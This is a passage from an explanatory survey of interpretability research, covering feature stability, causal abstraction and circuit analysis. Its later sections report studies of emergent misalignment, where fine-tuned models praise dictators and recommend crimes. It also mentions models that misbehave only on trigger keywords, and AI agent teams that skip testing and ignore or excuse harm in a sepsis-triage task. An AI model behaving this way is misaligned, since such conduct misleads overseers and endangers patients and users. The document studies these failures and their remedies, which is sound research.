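These are also at right angles to each other and span the same subspace, but the best match between the two sets has a similarity of only 0.67, so no feature counts as having reappeared under the 0.7 rule.

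Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The subspace that unstable features span in one run approximated the corresponding subspace in other runs well. But by one measure this subspace takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one run did about equally well on another. In artificial data where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

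Checking whether a feature recurs across training runs is a useful test of its label. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also produce features with plausible explanations, but few of those features recur. Recurrence doesn't show that a feature is atomic, though. A feature for blue squares could appear in every run because every run rewards the same shortcut.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, about the same as for neurons. The clear advantage of the feature circuits was that they contained only about a tenth as many units. Making the autoencoder four times larger did not raise reuse on any of the three tasks they checked.

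### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders describe the activity that a network produces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead divide up the weights that produce it. Their method, developed mainly at Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and writes a matching amount of the direction $u_c$ to its output. The pieces are trained so that only a few matter at any one token, and so that the network still works when the others are switched off, wholly or partly, in any combination. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training includes a search for the ones that do the most damage.

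This requirement discourages splitting. If the method replaced one real piece with ten narrow copies and marked only one as needed at each token, leaving the other nine on would make the output far too large, and the decomposition would fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold in a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the transcoders' size.

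The pieces also span attention heads. One head in the model looks like a typical previous-token head, but a single pair of pieces makes both that head and several others attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention in all of them. Treating each head as a unit would have split one mechanism into several parts.

The method does not yet give a reliable list of the model's parts. When the researchers ran only the pieces marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. A more thorough search for harmful combinations still found some that ruined the output. The pieces also varied between runs. On average, a piece's closest match in another run had a similarity of about 0.5 for each of the two directions, compared with 0.8 for the features of ordinary single-layer transcoders and 0.13 for untrained pieces. Bushnaq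 and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case some variation would remain even with a perfect method.

### Roles and fillers

Low reuse may sometimes result from the task rather than from a fault in the units. On the indirect-object task, Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred across examples, and Gemma still answered every question correctly. But removing each example's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. The model may be doing the same thing each time with different content.

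McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose a unit that separates the two. A filler is an item, such as "cats", and a role is its position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence. If a model simply added up its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. Multiplying each filler vector by a role vector keeps them apart. Let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

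$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the full proposal, a further linear transformation turns the matrix into the vector that the network uses.

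To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted such a formula to a network's internal vectors, then replaced the vectors with its output. The network's behaviour hardly changed. They found this structure in seven language models and studied one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also edit one pairing at a time. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

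The formula also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when the fitting data had never included that pairing. If the networks had a separate, unrelated feature for each pairing, the formula could not have predicted the vector for a new one, so this is good evidence that they combine roles and fillers systematically. A sparse autoencoder might still learn one feature for each pairing, for the same reason that it learns a feature for blue squares.

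The researchers have to propose the roles, which is easier for a sum or a short sentence than for a request for advice. A good fit also doesn't rule out other ways of binding words to positions. Because the formula replaces the whole process that produces a vector, it doesn't show which heads or neurons do the binding.

### Matching the unit to the question

None of the units that Li and Subramani tested was both stable across examples and specific to a task. Features came closest on addition, where reuse was 41% and removing the circuit reduced Gemma's accuracy to zero. Weight pieces and role–filler products have not been tested this way.

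Attention heads and MLP blocks are reasonable units for studying how information moves through a model or which mechanisms its tasks share, but they are usually too large for removing one ability without affecting the others. Neurons and features are better for that, provided the investigator checks that the chosen ones recur in new examples. The investigator needs fewer features than neurons, but retraining the autoencoder can change the features, while the neurons stay the same. A claim about an unstable feature is safer when restated as a claim about the subspace it belongs to.

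Weight pieces are most useful when a computation is spread over several heads, though so far the evidence comes from very small models. Role–filler products are the only units discussed here that were designed to explain how a model keeps track of who did what to whom.

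## How can a high-level explanation be checked against the parts beneath it?

Researchers can also explain a network with an algorithm, without specifying which heads, neurons or features carry it out. They might say that GPT-2 small picks "Mary" by discarding the repeated name. Such an explanation belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, and it can match all the model's outputs while being wrong about how the model produces them. To check it, researchers have to say which activity in the network corresponds to each step, change that activity, and see whether the network responds as the algorithm would.

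Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this check precise. They trace the idea back at least to a 1994 paper that Simon, who introduced near-decomposability, wrote with Iwasaki. The investigator proposes an algorithm with named variables and a mapping that converts the network's activity into values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then intervening:

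$$\tau(N_I) = A_{\omega(I)}$$

Here $I$ is a change inside the network, $N_I$ is the network's full state after that change, $\tau$ is the mapping, $\omega(I)$ is the matching change to the algorithm, and $A_{\omega(I)}$ is the algorithm's state after it. The equation must hold for every change that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and someone proposes that it first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. The network has two hidden neurons:

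$$h_1 = 2(a+b) - c, \qquad h_2 = (a+b) + 2c, \qquad \text{output} = \frac{h_1 + 3h_2}{5}$$

Neither neuron equals $a+b$, but a mapping can recover it from the two together, and $c$ as well:

$$a+b = \frac{2h_1 + h_2}{5}, \qquad c = \frac{2h_2 - h_1}{5}$$

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then sets one variable in the explanation to its source value and keeps the other at its base value. The researcher then converts both values back into neuron activities and lets the network finish running.

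| Run | a + b | c | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Source input: 4, 5, 7 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 23 | 16 |
| Base input, with a + b from the source | 9 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Making the same swap in the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network and the algorithm agree. This is activation patching with the added requirement that the algorithm predict the exact output for every pair of inputs.

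A rival algorithm might compute $b+c$ first and then add $a$. It gives the correct total for every input, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish the two. Under this algorithm, taking $b+c$ from the source should give 1 + 12 = 13, but no mapping can make this network behave that way consistently. Because the network has already merged $a$ and $b$ by this stage, the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce identical activity in both neurons, yet the swap should give 13 for the first and 14 for the second.

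Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s} \mathbb{1}\big[A_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big]$$

In this formula, $b$ is the base input, $s$ is the source, $n$ is the number of possible inputs, $X$ is a variable of the algorithm, and $V$ is the activity that the mapping assigns to it. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the three numbers can only be 0 or 1, the first algorithm scores 100%, and the rival scores 37.5% when the researcher assigns $b+c$ to the activity that carries $a+b$.

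An algorithm can fail this test even when it seems an obvious summary of the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, $x$ and $y$. One hidden neuron holds $x-y$ if that is positive, another holds $y-x$ if that is positive, a third holds $x+y$, and the output is half of their sum. For 7 and 4, the neurons hold 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7. They simplify this to an algorithm that finds which number is larger and then outputs it, and they present the result as an exact abstraction. But if we run the network on 7 and 4 and give the first two neurons the values they would have for 9 and 1, which are 8 and 0, the network outputs 9.5. The algorithm still outputs 7, because the first number is larger in both cases and the algorithm doesn't include the size of the difference, which the network uses.

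### An XOR network with thousands of explanations

Passing the test would mean more if only one explanation could pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one could in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

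They first looked for circuits by deleting different combinations of neurons and connections, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time on their own. Then they tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, requiring the labels to fit the neurons' activity from one layer to the next. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, making about 45,500 in total.

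They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. So by this standard the network implements two different algorithms, each in several places.

Part of this variety comes from converting graded activity to zeros and ones. In one circuit from another network of the same size, a first-layer neuron counts as a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) when the cutoff between 0 and 1 is −0.003, and as a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) when the cutoff is 0.321. The neuron's activity falls as more of the inputs are 1, and each label captures only one of the two drops. The search for circuits was also lenient, because it accepted circuits that worked alone even if the intact network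 did not depend on them.

The interchange test was much more selective, but it didn't narrow the options to a single formula. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that the second network could in principle have implemented, and only four had a perfect mapping.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to at least four, reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. It is therefore unclear what to expect of language models, which are far larger but also do far more, and nobody can list every circuit in one. The researchers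 also studied a network that was larger than the logic-gate networks and distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

### Mappings that do the network's work

The XOR mappings assigned whole neurons to each variable. A mapping that can mix neurons freely is easier to fit, and the adding network shows why that is risky. Give it a third hidden neuron, $h_3 = a$, which the output ignores. The hidden layer now distinguishes between all inputs, and a researcher can recover $b+c$ by subtracting $h_3$ from the output that the other two neurons would produce:

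$$b+c = \frac{h_1 + 3h_2}{5} - h_3$$

Suppose the mapping uses this quantity, $h_3$ and $h_1$ as its three coordinates. On the base input 1, 2, 3 they are 5, 1 and 3. Replacing the 5 with the source's 12 and converting back to neuron values leaves $h_1$ and $h_3$ unchanged and raises $h_2$ from 9 to 20.67. The output becomes 13, as the rival algorithm requires, and the same replacement gives the required output for every pair of inputs. The rival passes the test because the mapping takes $a$ from $h_3$, a neuron that has no effect on the output, and does the subtraction itself. Makelov and colleagues' number-copying network gave a misleading result in a similar way, through a unit that no other part of the network used.

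Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. If the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on every network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer;
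- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps; and
- the network does the task correctly.

Roughly, the second condition means that the mapping can recover the whole input from the network's activity and compute the algorithm's variables from it, even if the network doesn't compute them. The third means that the mapping can set the activity to values that make the network produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The original two-neuron adder avoids the problem because it doesn't meet the second condition. Transformers probably do meet it, since Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly does if rounding is ignored.

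A proof that a mapping exists does not guarantee that researchers will find it, so they also tried to train mappings. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models made for research, on the task of choosing between two names. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. When the mapping was a flexible neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It was also high on trained models too small to do the task.

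In an older experiment on a small network, mappings restricted to rotations fit much better in early layers than in the last one, which seemed to show where the relevant variables were located. The difference disappeared with flexible mappings. A result about a variable's location may therefore depend on which mappings the researcher allowed.

The flexible mappings had limits. One deliberately odd algorithm for the small network scored about 50% on a yes-or-no question with every kind of mapping, perhaps because the mappings were still too simple. For the language models, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names missing from the mapping's training data, apparently because the mapping had memorised facts about particular names.

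That failure suggests testing a mapping on inputs that differ systematically from its training data. A random split is not enough, since the flexible mappings did well on new sentences with familiar names. Another control is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the model. If it does as well there, the score on the trained model is no evidence about what that model has learned.

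Researchers can also restrict the mapping. Distributed alignment search, the standard method for finding one, normally allows only rotations of a layer's axes. In the three-neuron adder, a rotation still finds $a+b$ but cannot make the rival algorithm pass, because a change in the third neuron could then move the output by at most 0.63 times the amount that $b+c$ requires. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, accuracy with rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring rotations, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself did. A correct algorithm may also fail under rotations if the model doesn't store the relevant information in linear directions.

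They advise using linear mappings where there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the mapping's complexity. Neither step guarantees a unique explanation, since the XOR network had 159 perfect mappings even without mixing neurons. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can single out one explanation, because a rival may need only one more neuron.

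### 75 circuits for copying a word

Researchers can't search larger models exhaustively, but they can extract many circuits for one task and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for copying. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers made four sets of prompts from words of different frequency, from rare to very common, and a fifth from a mixture. They ran the search method ACDC three times for each set, with new prompts each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

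In the largest model, the overlap between circuits for two different sets of words (shared connections divided by all the connections in either) averaged only 0.37. The overlap between repeated runs on the same set was 0.39, so nearly all of the difference came from rerunning the search. Without the repeated runs, a researcher with one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have concluded that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

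The circuits also worked on each other's sets of words, scoring on average only 2 to 3 percentage points higher on their own set than on the others. Connections that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections common to all five recovered only 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. The largest model's circuits therefore overlapped heavily, but few connections appeared in all of them.

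An interchange test gave a similar result. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt with words of one frequency into a prompt with words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts used words of the same frequency. This is good evidence that the model represents rare and common answers in the same way. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds those answers, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where it may already have found them.

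Similar scores could also mean that the tests were not sensitive enough to detect a second mechanism, so the researchers trained ten small transformers to use two. Each prompt began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the later attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing the later MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the rules used different parts.

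| | Same rule, repeated runs | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of one circuit on the other's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

(Circuits of these sizes chosen at random would overlap by 0.14.) The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. But the control doesn't show that the method would separate two mechanisms that share most of their parts, which a pretrained model might have.

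A few results don't fit as well with a single mechanism. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer sets scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits for the more common words scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the others' connections. That is plausible, but it also means that the smaller circuits lacked something that rare words need. The model's answer also emerged in later layers when the words were rare. Finally, circuits had an advantage of about 2 to 3 points on their own words, which vanished when the researchers switched to zero ablation. But in the three largest models, zero ablation reduced accuracy almost to nothing, so an advantage could hardly have shown up.

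The pattern was similar in a second task, matching "is" or "are" to the subject of a sentence, although the researchers repeated only some of the tests. Both tasks are narrow, and all the models belong to one family. The circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, so the study could not have detected differences in which neurons or features were used within a block. It also cannot fully separate two possible reasons why the circuits vary. The model may contain several routes that can each perform the task, or the search may drop connections almost arbitrarily when none matters much by itself.

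### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

A proposed circuit can look more or less complete depending on which connections the researcher leaves intact when testing it. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 40 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. In an edge-level evaluation, the researcher keeps that connection and replaces what the head sends to the other 39 components. In a source-level evaluation, the researcher keeps all 40 connections because the head belongs to the circuit.

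Source-level evaluation is more lenient than edge-level evaluation because it lets through signals that the circuit does not include. The core common to all five sets of words was 22 percentage points more accurate at source level in the smallest Pythia model and 85 points more accurate in the largest. In the largest model, that core seems to do almost the whole task at source level but scores about 12% at edge level.

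Most published circuits have had only the easier test. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept whole heads when they tested the indirect-object circuit. This is a fair way to test which heads matter, but it provides little evidence about which connections between them matter, and the arrows in a circuit diagram are claims about connections. Comparing circuits only at source level would also have hidden how much they vary, because a proposed circuit can score near 100% even when many of the connections came from outside it.

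### Is one explanation needed?

The essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares two ways of simplifying a network to a chapter and a summary of a book. A circuit is like a chapter, which gives every word of one part but leaves the rest of the book unspecified, while an algorithm is like a summary, which covers the whole book without specifying the wording. The essay suggests studying parts closely to test a summary, and using a summary to choose which parts to study and to make sense of them.

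In the copying study, the summary is more secure than the details. The model copies in two steps, using previous-token heads and induction heads. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads that showed the typical induction pattern were in the core common to all five sets of words, and it was mostly the connections around them that changed from run to run. A claim about the two-step mechanism would have held for a new set of prompts, unlike a claim about the exact list of connections. The stable explanation is still about parts, but it describes them by their roles.

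The XOR network is a harder case because the algorithms themselves differed. This may not matter if we reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) do in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, much as biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the real level. This is a good answer when two explanations describe the network at different levels or serve different purposes. It is less satisfying for XOR, since Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level, by the same standard. They also give a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is adequate if it predicts and controls the network well enough. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian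 and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but predict the same results.

The copying circuits give the pragmatic reply some support. Removing any one of the 75 cut the model's accuracy on the task to less than half a percent. A developer who wanted to stop the copying on those prompts could therefore have removed any of them, without knowing which circuit was the right one or whether there was one.

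The reply is weaker when the explanation has to apply to new conditions. Two explanations can agree on every test so far and disagree on the next one, and the flexible mappings failed on new names. A researcher can test two surviving explanations on any input or intervention where their predictions differ. If their predictions never differ, the choice between them doesn't affect prediction or control, though it would still matter to someone who wants to know which steps the network takes.

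## What appears only in the whole model, or in several models working together?

Most of the explanations so far concern how a model chooses a single token. People also worry about behaviour that can't be seen in any single token. For example, a model may give malicious advice on many subjects, or a team of AI agents may build a less safe product than any of them would alone. Researchers often call such behaviour emergent, but the word has two meanings, with very different implications for explaining a system from its parts.

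### Weak and strong emergence

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a property weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules that govern a system's parts, but only by simulating every step in turn. One example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. These rules and the starting pattern determine everything that happens, but nobody knows a shortcut for predicting whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, will grow for ever. People had to run it to learn that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

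A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from facts about the parts, even in principle. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) thinks consciousness is the only clear case, and lists neural networks and the Game of Life as systems whose high-level behaviour can in principle be deduced from their parts. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic", because the whole would have to influence its parts in a way that doesn't come from the parts.

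Claims about the behaviour of AI systems need only weak emergence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a network and can compute its output for any input, but that this doesn't make its behaviour apparent. Users' messages and the random choice of tokens don't change this, since Bedau counts such things as external conditions that a simulation takes as given.

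Even weak emergence is hard to establish on Bedau's strict definition, which requires that no shortcut exists for predicting the behaviour without running the system, whether or not anyone has looked for one. Nobody has shown this for a language model's behaviour, and interpretability is partly a search for such shortcuts. Someone who knows about induction heads can predict, without running the model, that it will tend to complete a repeated phrase. The practical version of the definition is more useful here. It covers behaviour that researchers can at present derive from the parts only by running the system. This is still narrower than Wimsatt's definition, which also covers predictable systems such as the oscillator.

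### Bad code, bad advice and a toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models (trained them further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it.

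Nobody had predicted this from a model's internals. Researchers found it by asking questions and reading the answers, and looked inside afterwards.

Later that year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. To explain it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

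1. They measured how much each feature's activity on 44 test questions had risen, and kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They added each candidate's direction to the original model's activity, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.
3. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models and found that this reduced the misalignment.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature most.

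The strongest feature responds to speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Several other features relate to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. The fine-tuning rewards bad advice, and strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character makes that advice more likely but also brings out the character's other habits.

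The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. In these tests, misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because behavioural tests had already exposed the problem. They also acknowledge that this was an easy case, because the fault was known, a model could readily grade it, and there was only a brief period of fine-tuning to examine. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the important ones still came in the top 100, so an investigator unaware of the problem might have found them but would have had to recognise their significance.

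Behavioural tests also miss some problems. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work on models that look well behaved in general tests and misbehave only when a prompt contains certain keywords or resembles the training data. Internal monitoring would be most valuable in such cases.

### An evil character or ordinary generalisation?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

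Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before the fine-tuning by running Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the responses were identical, the difference in activity came from the description. For four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely in the same few dimensions of the residual stream. Removing those dimensions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random dimensions changed nothing. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning altogether rather than just the spread to other subjects. The reverse experiment is better evidence, because adding the persona dimensions without any fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4%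 of answers.

A trait of the whole model can also depend heavily on a few components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model on different kinds of bad advice. In each copy, they looked for the attention heads that contributed most to the difference in activity between misaligned and aligned responses. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced.

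| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, but the selected heads did better than all ten random sets in every copy. The misalignment that remained must have come from elsewhere in the network.

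Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They attribute emergent misalignment to ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activity on each of 822 test prompts was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. The smaller this distance, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were merely instructed to act evil did not consistently show this pattern.

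Li and colleagues also found that misalignment does not always have the same direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

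This is strong evidence against a single switch that turns a model evil. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that different datasets activate different mixtures of persona features. The mixture from insecure code was the most distinctive. Both results could fit the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a set of related characters in proportions that depend on the dataset.

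Researchers can also use the correlation with distance to predict which prompts will produce the worst answers before anyone runs the fine-tuned model, which makes emergent misalignment a little less emergent in the practical sense. They can't use the correlation alone to predict that fine-tuning will cause misalignment in the first place.

### From one token to a long answer

A circuit explains a choice made in one forward pass. A 500-token answer takes 500 passes, and each token becomes part of the input to every later pass. 500 circuits, one for each pass, would explain each choice given the text so far, but an investigator would still have to work out which early choices sent the answer in a particular direction.

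Small errors also compound. If an explanation had a 99% chance of reproducing each of a model's token choices, independently of the others, it would have only a 0.7% chance of reproducing an entire 500-token answer. Many of the errors would be harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym, but a wrong digit in a calculation could change everything after it.

Methods that work well on one token can miss what appears only in the whole model or in several models working together. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Its experiments patched activity only at the final token, and the paper acknowledges that this method cannot trace causes through the reasoning.

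One alternative is to use a larger unit than the token. *Thought Anchors* (2025) treats each sentence of a chain of thought as a step, and reruns the model many times from the start of each sentence to see which answers it reaches. If 40% of runs reach the answer 12 when they restart just before a certain sentence, and 90% do when they restart just after it, then writing that sentence raised the chance of that answer by 50 percentage points. Another method in the paper measures how much each sentence directly affects each later one.

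Resampling can find the turning points in a long answer, but it doesn't identify the heads or neurons that produced them. A sentence may also influence later text without accurately describing how the model reached its conclusion. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes how some researchers connect the text with the network's activity by tracking the model's confidence in its answer as it reasons.

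Haseeb and Tahir solved a related problem for misalignment, which has no characteristic token. They averaged the residual stream over whole responses to get a direction, then traced which attention heads contributed to it. This works for a trait that persists throughout an answer, such as tone or malice. It works less well for a proof, because the order of the steps matters and averaging would lose it.

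### Teams with a shared goal

An AI agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, for example to edit files or send messages. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model, for each of five Claude models from Anthropic. Each software team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight modules, one for each coder, and the coders could not message each other.

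One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even treating 27 of those 28 and nobody else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to trade safety against cost. In a second task, recommending news articles, a limit on misinformation conflicted with a target for views.

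On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents when both ran on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Lower safety scores generally came with better business scores, so the teams weren't simply failing. The same model balanced safety and business goals differently when several copies divided the work.

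Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they noticed harm less often. When they did notice it, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent.

The researchers estimated how much this mattered by comparing safety scores before and after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams before the adjustment and 3.9 points higher after it, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. This estimate is less certain than one from an experiment, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The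 model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Several obvious remedies, including a group chat, code review between agents, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, did not work reliably. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. It brought teams back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task and within a few points of it on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The document seems to have worked by making coders more cautious, since it did not increase testing.

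In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. For most of the newer models, teams and single agents differed only slightly even without an ethics lead.

### Agents that serve different people

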